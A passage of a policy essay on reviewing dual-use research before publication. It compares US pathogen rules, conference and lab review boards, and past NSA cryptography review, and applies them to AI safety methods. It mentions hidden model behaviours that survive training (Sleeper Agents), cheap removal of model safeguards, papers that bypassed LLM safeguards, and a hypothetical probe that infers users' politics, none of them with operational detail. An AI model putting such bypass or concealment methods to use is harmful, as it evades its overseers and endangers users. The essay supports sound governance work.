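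The group reviewed four projects over roughly eight years. Three went ahead after researchers changed them or removed parts, and the fourth received no funding, according to *High Risk Research* (2026) by the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress. In the same period, NIH supported about 200 to 300 proposals and projects a year that involved the agents on the older DURC list.

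Few projects may have met the definition, so a total of four does not by itself show that the screen was failing. But the advisory board suspected that NIH was referring too few. *NIH gain-of-function regulations are vague and secretive, advisers say*, an article by the campaigning group U.S. Right to Know, reports that the board found risky projects slipping through NIH's vague internal process and privately funded work largely out of view. GAO's *Public Health Preparedness* (2023) also found the review process unclear. GAO asked the department to set a standard for "reasonably anticipated", but the department had not done so by December 2025.

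When the board proposed wider rules in 2023, Lawfare's *Let the Experts Shape U.S. Biotech Regulations* raised the opposite concern, that scientists unsure which experiments were covered would avoid far too many. Both criticisms can be right, because a vague phrase lets a confident agency refer almost nothing and leads cautious scientists to avoid harmless work.

The 2024 policy merged the DURC rules with those for enhanced pathogens. It widened review, though by less than the government had first suggested, according to Science's *White House overhauls rules for risky pathogen studies* (2024). The epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch, a long-standing critic of lax oversight, gave it an A minus in an interview with Zimmer and Mueller (2024). He thought it clearer than the old guidance but regretted how little the public would learn about the risky projects. The policy had little time to work before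 President Trump ordered a replacement in May 2025, and NIH withdrew its rules for applying the 2024 version.

### The 2026 policy

The White House approved the current policy on 20 July 2026 and released it eight days later. It bars federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function" research, whereas earlier policies mostly required extra review.

The policy's definition has two conditions. The research must seek, achieve or run a substantial risk of achieving one of the outcomes in the table's right-hand column. It must also be capable of causing "significant negative societal consequences", such as an outbreak that overwhelms hospitals or a disease that ruins trade in a major crop. Under the policy, such harm "could include an information hazard", so dangerous information may count even if no microbe escapes.

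The policy's drafters describe it as a move from checking lists to assessing risk. Suppose a scientist wants to make an obscure gut bacterium resistant to an antibiotic to study how resistance spreads. Under the 2012 policy, she could have ended her assessment once she saw that her bacterium was not among the 15 listed agents. The policy now covers every microbe, as UCLA (2026) has told its researchers, so she has to judge what the resistant strain could do to society.

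A researcher applying for funding states in writing whether her work is, or could become, dangerous gain-of-function research, and an official at her university certifies that the application is accurate. If she answers no, the funding agency checks her answer. If the work might qualify, she and a university committee of at least five qualified people write an analysis of its risks and benefits. If the agency is seriously considering the proposal, it then needs a full assessment and a plan for changing the experiment so that no dangerous outcome occurs. A single national body reviews these documents, normally within 90 days, and advises the agency whether the project falls outside the ban. The agency makes the final decision.

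The policy calls this body an "independent third-party review body". It is independent of the scientist and her university, but less so of the government. Funding agencies set it up, officials sit on it with outside experts, and police and intelligence agencies may supply information. It must publish a yearly account of its recommendations, without sensitive details.

Researchers could answer "no" to every question. To discourage this, the review body may check a random sample of up to a quarter of all negative declarations each year. At that maximum rate, a person who made one false declaration in each of four years would have about a 32 per cent chance ($0.75^4$) of avoiding every check. Reviewers might also check a false declaration and fail to recognise the problem.

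The penalties add to the deterrent. Violations can lead to the loss of grants, and recipients must accept that obeying the policy is "material" to the government's decision to pay them. The term comes from the False Claims Act, which lets the government sue people who obtain public money by deception. The government may also treat a scientist's violation as her employer's, which gives universities a reason to check that their scientists comply. A scientist who finds during a project that her work may meet the definition must stop at once and report it within 24 hours.

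The policy separately bans funding for life-sciences research in "countries of concern" and for foreign institutions and people on a government list. Other work abroad needs an assessment of whether local oversight is adequate.

Much of this system does not exist yet. The review body is due by 18 October 2026, agency guidance by mid-November and university procedures by mid-January 2027. According to NIH's *Release of U.S. Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), projects that NIH has already paused stay paused until it sets its own requirements.

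### Too permissive or too restrictive

Those pauses are an early example of what can happen when a judgement of risk replaces a list. According to a statement reposted in OncoDaily's *The Full List of Potential dGOF Projects was Ordered for Pause*, staff at NIH's infectious-disease institute had to list every project that might count as dangerous gain-of-function research, and then removed those they judged not to qualify. NIH's principal deputy director overruled them and ordered a pause for the whole original list. A Chinese magazine article carried in 虎嗅网's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026) reports that 40 projects were paused, about half of them on tuberculosis, which spreads slowly and responds to treatment. Both accounts are second-hand. If they are accurate, specialists tried to apply the kind of judgement that a risk-based rule needs, and their superiors preferred the longer list.

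In *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews* (Reardon, 2026), Lipsitch said the policy's implementation could range "from too permissive to too restrictive". The immunologist Gigi Gronvall thought the policy was meant to "put a chill" on anything to do with infectious disease. The American Society for Microbiology also objected, and its strategy chief said in CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration* that the country should pay for safer facilities and training instead of risking a ban on research that helps detect and treat disease.

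The WHO took a different approach in its *Global guidance framework for the responsible use of the life sciences* (2022), which is voluntary and prohibits no research. It sets out shared values and gives governments, funders, institutions, publishers and scientists practical suggestions for managing risk, from a project's conception to the use of its results. Each country decides how to turn these suggestions into rules. This suits countries with very different laws and laboratories, and the framework also covers private research that American funding conditions do not. But a laboratory that ignores the advice faces no penalty unless its government or funder has acted on it.

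### What a list could contain in AI safety

Some scholars want to apply the DURC approach to AI. Grinbaum and Adomaitis (2024), in *Dual use concerns of generative AI and large language models*, argue that its criteria could be redefined for language models. They value the framework partly because it would make society more aware of what the technology can do. Brenneis (2025), in *Assessing dual use risks in AI research*, wants dual-use checks early in the research process because AI is hard to govern later. The bird flu case supports checking early, because the board had few options left by the time it read the manuscripts.

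Both proposals concern AI research in general. For safety methods, the first difficulty is deciding what to list. The closest equivalent to a list of pathogens would be a list of powerful models, perhaps defined by the computing power used to train them. Such a list might work for research into dangerous capabilities, but it works badly for safety methods, because most of them can be used on many models, and a censor can do a great deal of harm with an ordinary model.

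A list of outcomes, like the Fink report's, is more promising. For the methods described so far, it might flag research that:

- makes it cheaper to strip a model of its safeguards;
- hides a behaviour so well that tests or further training leave it in place;
- lets an operator change what a model tells people without their noticing;
- picks out users by their opinions or plans;
- makes a system look safer in a test than it is in use.

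This list is invented, but applying it shows that a broad reading of the third item would send most alignment research to review. The *Sleeper Agents* experiment clearly meets the second item, and a probe that detects protesters meets the fourth. Constitutional AI meets the third, and so does almost any method that gives developers finer control over a model. Biologists who make a germ more dangerous usually do so to learn how it spreads or how a vaccine might fail, whereas finer control is usually the goal of alignment research.

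The American policy avoids this with its second condition, which concerns serious harm to society. An AI version would need a similar condition with different contents. The 2024 and 2026 definitions would both probably miss a model that hides a massacre. Ball and Hackemann's human-rights test could cover such cases if reviewers from different cultures could agree on how to apply it.

### Judging the consequences in advance

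A screen based on consequences works only if somebody can estimate them, and experts in biology disagree about them even in hindsight. GAO asked eight experts what gain-of-function research had achieved. Four said it had helped lead to vaccines and treatments, and four disagreed. One of the sceptics argued that drugs and vaccines respond to threats found in nature, and that nobody knows whether a mutation made in a laboratory will ever appear there. Seven of the eight knew of no outbreak that had definitely come from such research, while the eighth believed "beyond a reasonable doubt" that it had caused the COVID-19 pandemic. Because specialists disagree this much about completed experiments, a university committee can hardly be confident about the consequences of one that has not begun.

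The 2026 policy applies a more modest test at the first stage. An outcome counts as possible if relevant experts would expect it with "non-trivial likelihood", and they can ignore what is technically possible but highly unlikely. Much then depends on the choice of experts, but they don't have to predict everything that could follow.

AI researchers can often test a misuse safely, whereas a virologist cannot release a virus to find out how far it will spread. The inventor of a training method could take a small model, replace the harmlessness principles with a censor's, and record how many prompts and how much computing time it took before the model stopped discussing a massacre. Nobody would be hurt if she kept the model private and deleted it afterward. Reviewers could then use her measurements to judge how easy the misuse is, while biologists often have to rely on opinion.

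The trial would not show whether the method makes censorship more likely. A method could do very well in the trial but make little difference in practice if a crude word filter is good enough for censorship.

### Research without a laboratory

Biological research depends on physical materials and facilities, which gives regulators several places to intervene. American laboratories must register with a federal programme before holding the most dangerous pathogens. Biosafety committees can inspect buildings, and companies that make DNA to order can refuse a sequence. Nextgov's *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026) reports that the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic were among those who signed an open letter in June 2026 asking Congress to make screening of DNA orders compulsory.

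Screening of DNA orders is also moving away from lists. Ram (2026) reports in *New DNA Screening Standard Has No Clear Playbook* that from 13 October 2026, American suppliers will have to catch sequences that are dangerous because of what they do, even if they resemble nothing on a government list. Guidance on how to do this had still not appeared in early October. A screener can study a DNA sequence to try to work out what it does, but what an AI safety method does may depend on a file that its user has not written yet.

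The 2026 policy treats computing much more lightly than laboratory work. Its ban applies once a scientist proposes to create or modify an agent that a computer has helped to design. Purely computational research remains eligible for funding, even if it designs new biological agents, unless it involves a listed foreign entity. The White House will also convene officials from several agencies to monitor developments that combine AI and biology. The advisory board had already discussed programs that could work out how to make a pathogen spread faster (Zimmer and Mueller, 2022), so the gap is not the result of overlooking software.

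There is a reasonable case for regulating laboratory work but not designs that exist only on a computer. A design can't infect anyone by itself, and using it takes materials, equipment and skill, so regulators have a second chance to intervene. AI safety methods often offer no such chance, because anyone with a suitable model can immediately use a list of principles written for censorship. The nearest equivalents to a licensed pathogen are computing power and the weights of advanced models. Controlling access to them could make it harder for outsiders to filter a large model's training data or retrain it. These controls wouldn't restrain a company that already has both, and they would do little to stop someone from rewriting a system prompt.

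Screening in biology also relies on the honesty of the people it covers. The scientist with the gut bacterium does not want to cause an epidemic, so she declares how others might misuse her results, and her university checks whether she has overlooked anything. A similar form might work quite well for an AI researcher worried about misuse through release. But with insider misuse, the person filling in the form may be planning the harm or working for a company that is, and a developer that has trained its chatbot to favour one political party will not declare it.

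Random checks could help, but the checkers would need to look at the details that determine what the research will produce. A grant proposal in biology names the microbe and the change the scientist hopes to make, so a reviewer can roughly predict the result. Constitutional AI trains a model using a written list of principles, but an accurate description of the method need not say which principles later users will write, so a reviewer who approved it in 2022 would have learned nothing about the lists that companies have written since.

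## Who reviews research before publication

When a paper meets a definition of dual-use research, someone still has to read it and decide what should happen to it. In AI safety research, the reviewers could be the authors, their colleagues, a board inside the laboratory, a conference, an outside committee or a government. They differ in how well they understand the work, what they stand to gain or lose, and whether anyone has to follow their advice.

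In a hypothetical paper, three researchers at an AI company build a probe that reads a chatbot's activations and detects when a user is disguising the purpose of their questions, for instance by asking how to make a nerve agent one innocent-looking step at a time. In a side experiment, they retrain the probe on a few hundred conversations with people whose politics they know. It then guesses with 85 per cent accuracy which party a new user supports, although the conversations are about recipes and homework. Detecting disguised questions could help prevent a chemical attack. The political result would interest a secret police force, and the company's customers would probably want to know that a probe can infer their politics.

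| Reviewer | Independent of the authors? | When it usually sees the work | Can it stop publication? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Authors | No | Throughout | Yes |
| Colleagues | Partly | When the authors ask | No |
| Laboratory board | Of the team, but not of the company | Before submission | If the company's leaders agree |
| Conference | Usually | After the work is finished | Only at that conference |
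| Outside committee | Mostly | Depends on its rules | Depends on its rules |
| Government | Yes | At funding or before publication | Depends on the law |

### Authors and their colleagues

The authors understand the probe best, and they can change the project while it is under way. Partnership on AI, a non-profit coalition of companies, universities and civil-society groups, makes six recommendations in *Managing the Risks of AI Research* (2021), two each for researchers, research leaders, and conferences and journals. It wants researchers to state what is new in their work and why they did it, discuss its possible consequences, and report how much computing power it took. Readers can use the last of these to judge what someone would need to copy the work for misuse. Partnership on AI also wants researchers to discuss consequences routinely, for example by holding seminars on what could go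 wrong.

The length of the discussion should depend on the size of the advance, and it should focus on what the new work adds, which would spare readers a lot of boilerplate. For example, the paper on the probe could cite other work on the general dangers of surveillance and then explain that a few hundred labelled conversations are enough to infer someone's politics.

But authors may lack the skill to judge their own work. Partnership on AI acknowledges that researchers rarely have training in risk assessment or know enough about society to predict how people will use a discovery. They may also have reasons to say little. A frank account of the dangers could cost them funding or lead a conference to reject the paper, and a rival could publish first during a long review. Partnership on AI therefore asks research leaders to commend people who point out harms and to raise the subject when a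 team is choosing its projects. Praise seems a small reward compared with a lost publication. Discussing harms early is more promising, because at that stage the probe's authors could still have dropped the side experiment or tried it on fictional users.

Colleagues can catch some of what authors miss. In *Needed*, Kosoy (2020) called on alignment researchers to agree on which results they should publish, since work meant to make AI safer sometimes also makes it more capable. One respondent wanted researchers to consult a few senior colleagues before publishing anything doubtful. Otherwise the least cautious individual effectively decides for everyone, a problem related to the unilateralist's curse. That respondent admitted that consultation would still leave the decision to the least cautious organisation. Another respondent proposed a list of trusted people willing to give feedback in confidence.

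Kosoy accepted that any such policy would be voluntary, though people who pledged to follow it might earn more trust and gain access to unpublished work. Participants also disagreed about who should write it. Kosoy wanted guidelines for alignment researchers only, because other AI researchers were the people Kosoy most wanted to keep dangerous results from. A critic thought it unwise to decide what to hide from a community without consulting it. Relying on the narrower group would be a weakness in reviewing the probe paper, because researchers who work on finding dangerous users may all see the probe as a safety tool.

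### What conferences ask of authors

Conferences have more influence over authors because academic careers depend on publication. NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, required a statement of broader impacts in 2020 and added a checklist on ethics and reproducibility in 2021. The International Conference on Machine Learning has a similar rule, which authors can often satisfy with a stock sentence.

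Partnership on AI proposes that ordinary conference reviewers check whether authors have thought seriously about consequences, much as they check whether authors have read earlier work. A separate process would decide whether a paper is too harmful to publish. A reviewer could then mark down the probe paper for ignoring surveillance without having to judge whether the paper is too harmful to publish.

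The organisation also thinks that clear procedures would protect publishers from public embarrassment. In 2020 a large group of researchers wrote an open letter to the publisher Springer about a paper that claimed to predict criminality from photographs of faces. A university press release had said that Springer would publish the paper. Springer replied that it had only been under consideration for a conference and had been rejected.

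Getting authors to discuss a risk is much easier than getting them to reduce it. *Recognition Without Mitigation* (Happe and Cito, 2025, revised 2026) examined 54 papers about AI agents that carry out hacking attacks. A company can use such an agent to find its own weaknesses, but a criminal can use it to attack someone else's computers. In 31 of the papers (57 per cent), the authors recognised that their work was dual-use. Only eight papers (15 per cent) reported a concrete countermeasure, which could be disclosing a newly found flaw to those able to fix it, restricting access to the agent for security reasons, or giving defenders advice specific to AI attackers. The figure rises to 33 per cent if generic advice, such as keeping systems well secured, is counted.

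The researchers were much more careful about accidents in their own laboratories. In 91 per cent of the papers, they described at least one precaution, such as running the agent in an isolated environment. But half the papers came with source code or attack prompts that a criminal could reuse. In nine, the researchers had got around a language model's safeguards, and none of these papers mentioned telling the model's developer how.

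Happe and Cito could count only the precautions reported in the papers, and some authors may have taken others. Forty-three per cent of the papers included no information on whether the code was available, and some of those teams may have withheld the code on purpose. When Happe and Cito made a very generous count, treating every such omission as a precaution and including generic advice, the share of papers with a countermeasure rose to 70 per cent.

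The sample showed no clear benefit from peer review. It contained 35 papers from a database of reviewed publications and 19 that had been posted online but were not in the database. Papers in the second group were about one and a half times as likely to discuss ethics, but neither this nor the other differences between the groups were statistically significant.

Most of the papers appeared before security conferences tightened their rules. Happe and Cito compared the 2026 requirements of six such conferences, all of which may reject a paper that handles ethics badly. Two of them, USENIX Security and the IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy, require every paper to have an ethics section. USENIX Security also requires authors to describe how they reduced possible harms or list the remaining risks. Only USENIX Security and ACM CCS specifically mention dual use, and they make addressing it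 conditional or merely encourage it. Two other conferences cover ethics in one or two sentences.

Happe and Cito doubt that these rules will close the gap, since authors can satisfy most of them by writing about harm. They report that Ashurst and colleagues, in a 2022 study of NeurIPS impact statements, also found that a norm alone does not lead authors to address harms. A better form might ask what the authors did to prevent misuse and which risks they chose to accept. The probe's authors could easily write a thoughtful paragraph on surveillance, but would find it harder to explain why they were releasing a file that sorts people by party.

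Even a strict conference can't stop researchers from posting a rejected paper online the same afternoon. By the time reviewers see the paper, the probe already exists, as the altered bird flu viruses did. Conference rules can also discourage caution. Partnership on AI describes a team that withholds its training data as too dangerous to release and then has its paper rejected because the conference requires public data.

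### A board inside the laboratory

A company can review its researchers' work before anyone outside sees it. In *Publication Policies and Model-Sharing Decisions*, Wasil, Siegmann and colleagues propose that each leading AI laboratory set up a Catastrophic Risk Review Board. The board would have at least one member from each of the technical safety, governance and security teams, and could call on outsiders when needed.

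Suppose the probe paper goes to a board of five volunteers. They would exempt most papers after reading the abstract and skimming the relevant parts, but because this one includes the side experiment, they read it in full. They consider the short-term and long-term effects of publishing it, then send a report to the company's leaders. They can recommend publishing the paper, withholding it, or publishing it with certain details removed. Wasil and colleagues let each laboratory decide whether the board's recommendation is binding.

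Wasil and colleagues encourage researchers to approach the review board as early as possible, preferably while planning a project. The board would also use a questionnaire about issues such as misuse, competition between laboratories and alternatives to full publication. Similar checklists have reduced fatal complications in surgery, but Wasil and colleagues warn that researchers could fill one in as a formality or use it to justify a decision they had already made.

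The proposal would add fairly little work. OpenAI listed 18 publications for 2022, and from such figures Wasil and colleagues estimated that a board would give only three to ten decisions a full review. A deadline of, say, two weeks would limit delays. Similar bodies already existed, such as a DeepMind committee that met every fortnight to discuss projects, papers and collaborations. Partnership on AI also recommends approving low-risk work quickly, because researchers may avoid an overly cumbersome review process. It worries that small organisations will struggle if elaborate internal review becomes the standard.

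The people on such a board understand the work and have already signed the company's confidentiality agreements, so few new people learn anything dangerous. But they may not be independent, and Wasil and colleagues concede that a member who knows the leaders are eager to publish may keep quiet for fear of retaliation. They suggest that the leaders openly support the board and listen to its members, which helps only if the leaders want to hear objections.

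The pressure can also favour secrecy. The probe's side experiment shows that the company could work out its customers' politics from conversations about dinner. Its leaders might want to suppress that result, and under the proposal the board considers corporate interests alongside catastrophic risks. The board could recommend removing the experiment because a police force might copy it, which would also spare the company bad publicity. Outsiders would have no reason to suspect that anything was missing. Partnership on AI raises a similar possibility, that a company could use a restrictive publication policy to protect its intellectual property while presenting the policy as responsible.

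The board might also overlook some harms because Wasil and colleagues want it to concentrate on long-term catastrophes. They count AI-assisted surveillance as misuse, so the board would probably pay attention to the secret police. But political profiling by the company itself, to sell advertising, would probably not qualify as a long-term catastrophe.

### An outside committee

*Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (Navaie, 2026) contains the most detailed proposal for outside review. The proposal is part of ECAISA, a code of eight principles for documenting and checking claims about AI safety. Under the code, researchers publish their data, software and trained models unless they have a documented reason to withhold them. A committee has to approve each restriction because Navaie worries that, without a procedure for exceptions, laboratories could use "information hazard"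 as an excuse to hide whatever they like.

The committee has at least three members: the lead researcher, a safety reviewer who took no part in the study, and an outside expert in the subject. A company can replace the outside expert with its own safety team if the work involves trade secrets, but the committee must still include a named outsider if the paper claims that a method reduces the risk of catastrophic or deceptive failures. If the claim will be used to justify releasing a system or making a governance decision, the committee must be a standing body that keeps minutes, like the boards that review medical research on people.

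The probe paper would need a named outsider because it claims to help prevent a chemical attack. If it made a more modest claim, such as that the probe is faster than earlier ones, all three members could work for the company, because the safety reviewer has to be independent of the study but not of the company.

Finding an outside reviewer may be difficult. Many of the people who can judge a new probe work for competing companies, and others may hope for a job or a grant from the company whose research is under review. Partnership on AI suggests a shared pool of advisers, including security specialists, social scientists and members of affected communities, who would sign non-disclosure agreements. This could widen the choice of reviewers, since someone who has studied political policing can judge how a regime would use the probe without following all the mathematics. But the non-disclosure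 agreement would also stop reviewers from telling the public what the company had decided to hide.

Once the committee has met, it fills in and signs a form with five parts. For the side experiment, the answers might be:

1. *Who could misuse the material, how and on what scale.* A government that runs a chatbot, or can give orders to a company that does, could sort millions of users by their politics.
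2. *How plausible and how serious the harm is.* Retraining the probe took the team one afternoon. In some countries, the people it identified could go to prison.
3. *Whether the researchers can reduce the danger.* They can remove the retrained probe and the labelled conversations from the release and still report the overall accuracy.
4. *How widely to release the work.* The paper becomes public in edited form, and vetted researchers can apply to see the rest. (ECAISA has four levels of release.)
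5. *When to reconsider.* The committee will look again in a year, or sooner if another team publishes a similar probe.

A missing answer counts against the restriction, so a laboratory cannot just declare its work too dangerous to share.

Suppose the company asks to withhold the whole side experiment. Its lead researcher argues that a police force could learn from the announcement alone that the idea works, which fairly describes an idea hazard. The outsider replies that the announcement would also warn users, who otherwise have no reason to think that a question about soup reveals how they vote. They agree on the answers above. Navaie's procedure would not have resolved a disagreement, because it requires signatures but has no rule for a split committee.

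The committee then records the level of release, the date for reconsidering it, the kinds of material withheld and the names of the members who signed in a public log. Outsiders can see from the log that the company has held something back, which a laboratory's private board would never have told them. It is harder to tell whether material was withheld because it was dangerous or because it was embarrassing. If the company had got its way, the entry would have listed experimental results as well as the data and trained model, and few readers would have guessed that the results were withheld to avoid embarrassment.

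The members' names also appear in the paper. Navaie expects this to make them more careful, because critics will know whom to hold responsible. For claims used to justify a system's release, the chair must also attest that the committee answered all five parts in good faith. However, publishing the names lets anyone who wants the retrained probe find out exactly who has seen it. Every review increases the number of people who know the dangerous details, and an outside reviewer may not have a company's security staff to protect their computer.

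Anyone who disagrees with a restriction can appeal through a public corrections channel. They can argue that the restriction is too broad or poorly justified, that the committee was not independent enough, or that the company has kept material secret past the date for reconsidering it. A second committee then reviews the case, and at least half its members must not have taken part in the first decision. A privacy campaigner could check the names and the date in the log, but she would find it harder to show that the restriction was too broad, because she could not examine the material. Up to half of the people hearing her appeal might also have approved the restriction the first time.

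The procedure also has a gap, because it requires a committee only when researchers want to withhold something. The researchers behind the probe could have posted everything online, including the file that sorts people by party, without getting any signatures. Navaie's committee therefore protects against unjustified secrecy far better than against reckless publication. The board that Wasil and colleagues propose instead reviews papers that researchers want to publish. A laboratory could use both, sending a paper to its own board first and then to an outside committee if the board recommended holding anything back.

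Navaie describes the code as a proposal that still needs testing. Its scoring system was tried on eight alignment papers, including *Constitutional AI*, but that trial did not test the committee. A trial with a conference, funder or laboratory would be the last of four planned stages. Navaie also expects few companies to adopt the code alone, because it would burden them but not their competitors. Conferences, funders or regulators could change this by requiring the code.

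### Government review and cryptography

The researchers could withhold the retrained probe and still publish a useful paper, but a mathematician often cannot withhold a proof, because the proof is the contribution. The closest precedent for formal safety methods is therefore cryptography, where American researchers once sent their work to an intelligence agency for review. The two fields also overlap, since a theorem about hiding a backdoor in a neural network can also be a result in cryptography.

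*Voluntary Restraints on Research with National Security Implications* (Wallerstein, 1982) recounts the series of quarrels that led to the arrangement. Until the 1970s, cryptography was largely a government field. In 1977 the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers planned a symposium with several important papers on new codes, and received a letter warning that the talks might break arms export law. The writer, Joseph Meyer, gave only his home address but turned out to work for the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications and protects American ones. The symposium went ahead, and professors presented some of their students' papers so that their universities would back them in any court case. The NSA's director later denied that the agency had tried to suppress the research, and a Senate committee found that Meyer had acted on his own.

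In the same year, the computer scientist George Davida applied through his university for a patent on an encryption device. The Patent Office ordered him to keep the invention secret or face a $10,000 fine and two years in prison. It gave no reasons and did not say how he could appeal. After public protests, the office withdrew the order in June 1978.

The dispute reached research funding in 1980, when the NSA told the National Science Foundation that publishing the likely results of two projects it was considering funding would harm national security. The applicants were Leonard Adleman and Ronald Rivest, two of the inventors of the widely used RSA encryption method. The foundation funded Adleman's project, but he had to submit any result that might need classification and wait up to 60 days for a decision before publishing it. Rivest's university, M.I.T., objected to these terms, partly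 because it already sent its cryptography papers to the NSA when it sent them to other experts for comment. Rivest received his grant in September 1981, after the two sides agreed on new wording.

Meanwhile, the American Council on Education had formed a group of nine to find a compromise. It included mathematicians, computer scientists, university administrators and the NSA's chief lawyer. The group rejected compulsory review, partly because its members had no security clearances and felt unable to judge how much secrecy the country needed. They also thought researchers would cooperate more readily with a voluntary system. The NSA would invite authors to send in their manuscripts when they submitted them to a journal. It would return them promptly and explain, as far as it could, any changes it wanted. An author who disagreed could appeal to a committee of five, two appointed by the NSA's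 director and three by the president's science adviser. Neither authors nor journals had to accept the outcome.

Davida was the only member of the group to dissent. He argued that nobody could reliably separate basic research from knowledge that applied directly to real codes, and he feared that a voluntary system would become a step towards a compulsory one.

By 1982 the NSA had handled about 46 papers. It judged that two of them affected national security, and Wallerstein reports that both cases were resolved to everyone's satisfaction. This is a good record for a voluntary system, and it compares well with the earlier threats. But the record covers only authors who chose to take part, and 46 papers are too few to show how the system would have handled a serious disagreement.

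The NSA was less satisfied. It worried about the precedent and about reviewing papers while journals were already considering them. Most of all, it feared that a "blockbuster" paper reporting a radical breakthrough might still be published. It expected this danger to grow as private companies drew more researchers into the field.

That concern helps explain why the arrangement was hard to sustain. Wallerstein thought it depended on unusual conditions. Cryptography had only a few dozen researchers, most of whom worked with one another, and they published fewer than 100 papers a year. The agency reviewing them had great expertise and seldom found a problem. The field has since become large and international, so a voluntary request from one American agency could no longer reach most of its researchers. AI research is even further from those conditions. One person who replied to Kosoy had heard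 that nobody could read all the papers submitted to NeurIPS before the next year's conference.

The NSA had expertise, but it also had a stake in the result, because its staff had to break foreign codes and this became harder whenever someone published a better one. Too much secrecy could also have weakened national security, since American businesses needed strong codes to protect themselves from fraud and sabotage. A government asked to review the probe paper would have a similar conflict if it wanted to know which of its citizens supported the opposition, and it would have to be given a copy to carry out the review.

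## Weighing publication against secrecy

Reviewers of a dual-use paper must recommend publishing or withholding it. Publication may help people who want to cause harm, but it may also help those trying to stop them, and which effect is larger depends on the method. When several groups have the same result, one group's careful decision to withhold it is not enough to keep it secret, because any of the others can release it.

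### What misusers and defenders gain

Shevlane and Dafoe (2020), in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, set out a way to compare the two effects. They ask whether would-be misusers, whom they call "attackers", would have obtained the knowledge anyway, by discovering it themselves or learning it from one another. If so, publication adds little harm. They also ask whether attackers could use what they read, since an attacker has to come across the work and understand it, and may then need money, equipment or further knowledge.

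The people who gain most from a publication are skilled enough to apply a result but not to discover it. For example, a state with its own AI laboratory could probably have worked out for itself how to use Constitutional AI for censorship. Someone who can only chat with a model cannot retrain it, however clear the paper is. A political consultancy with a few engineers and an open-weight model is in between, and it would learn the most. Who benefits also depends on what the researchers release. An idea mainly helps skilled groups that had nearly found it themselves, code helps less skilled ones, and a trained model helps people who cannot afford to train their own.

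Shevlane and Dafoe ask the same questions about defenders. A warning is worth little, for example, if the danger is already obvious. They then ask how many more people would work on a solution after publication, whether a good solution exists, and how hard it would be to get everyone to adopt it.

Shevlane and Dafoe exclude the argument, sometimes made by authors, that a paper makes no difference because another team will soon publish the same thing. If every team relied on it, they would all publish and each could blame the others. Shevlane and Dafoe want researchers to decide as they would like the whole field to decide. They also recommend judging a line of research instead of a single paper, because later work may remove the weakness that made the first version seem harmless.

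The framework deals only with deliberate misuse and leaves out most other effects of publication, such as economic growth and public involvement in science. A paper could therefore make misuse somewhat worse and still be worth publishing.

### Why software flaws are a poor guide

In 2019 OpenAI held back the larger versions of GPT-2, an early language model, because it feared people would use them to mass-produce fake reviews and news. It released the model in stages and called this an experiment in "responsible disclosure". The term comes from computer security, where researchers who find a flaw in a program usually tell its maker before they tell the public.

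OpenAI's critics also drew on computer security. A team at the University of Washington built Grover, a model that writes fake news, and published the code so that others could study the threat. Two master's students at Brown University made their own version of GPT-2 to show that withholding it was futile. One of them complained to Shevlane and Dafoe that security researchers often wait only about a month before going public, whereas OpenAI had waited several.

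Disclosure works well for software because defenders can respond. Once a company knows about a flaw, it can often write a patch within weeks. The patch removes the flaw completely and reaches users through automatic updates. Hackers also have a fair chance of finding the flaw themselves, so secrecy offers limited protection.

In other fields, publication helps defenders less. In 2003 a computer security researcher published a way to work out a building's master key from one ordinary key. The only complete remedy was to stop using master keys, which meant changing locks by hand all over the world. Locksmiths called him irresponsible. Nuclear engineering is a more extreme case, because the design of a uranium centrifuge helps a country build a bomb but does not help its neighbour protect itself.

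Shevlane and Dafoe think AI misuse is often more like a flaw in physical locks than a flaw in software, because it exploits ordinary social habits. In one case, criminals used a synthetic voice to impersonate a chief executive on the telephone. No patch can stop people from recognising one another by voice. A program that detects synthetic voices might have to monitor everyone's calls, and attackers can train their own systems to evade it. Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively conclude, without measurements, that publishing AI research will harm security in a significant fraction of cases, and more often than publishing software flaws does.

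Developers can fix only some of the weaknesses that safety research exposes. If a researcher finds a prompt that gets around the safeguards of a company's chatbot, the company can change its filters for every user at once. But if she finds a cheap way to strip the safeguards from a model whose weights are public, nobody can repair the copies people have already downloaded.

### A worked comparison

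Shevlane and Dafoe give no formula. The one below is a simplified summary of their framework, with an extra term for the benefits they leave out. The value of publishing is

$$V = (1-m)\,r\,L + B - (1-k)\,u\,H.$$

The first term is the harm publication helps defenders prevent, and the last is the harm it helps misusers cause. $B$ stands for all other benefits, such as scientific progress. The table defines the remaining symbols and gives invented values for two methods. One is a test that detects political slant in a chatbot by asking the same question in many ways, and the other is the cheap procedure for stripping safeguards from public models.

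| | Slant test | Safeguard removal |
|---|---|---|
| $k$: chance that misusers get the method anyway | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| $u$: chance that they can use it | 0.4 | 0.8 |
| $H$: harm if they do | 50 | 100 |
| $m$: chance that defenders get it anyway | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| $r$: chance that they can respond | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| $L$: harm that their response prevents | 60 | 100 |
| $B$: other benefits | 5 | 10 |

A dishonest developer could study the slant test to write answers that pass it, so publication has a cost. The result is still positive:

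$$V = 0.8 \times 0.5 \times 60 + 5 - 0.5 \times 0.4 \times 50 = 24 + 5 - 10 = 19.$$

For safeguard removal, the result is strongly negative:

$$V = 0.5 \times 0.1 \times 100 + 10 - 0.7 \times 0.8 \times 100 = 5 + 10 - 56 = -41.$$

With the other values unchanged, publishing the second method is worthwhile only if $k$ exceeds about 0.81. If the procedure were already circulating on hacking forums, $k$ might be 0.9 and $V$ would be 7. Two reviewers who disagree about this paper could therefore set aside their general views on openness and check what the forums already contain.

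Nobody knows such numbers precisely, and a researcher who wants to publish can easily choose favourable ones. For example, if she follows Shevlane and Dafoe's advice about deciding for the whole field, she should not raise $k$ because of a rival team's forthcoming paper.

### When many groups hold the same result

Even honest estimates of the value of publishing a method vary, and the most optimistic group can publish without asking the others. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) call this problem the unilateralist's curse in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*. When several well-meaning people can each take a step alone, the step will be taken too often, because one person who overestimates its value is enough to make it happen.

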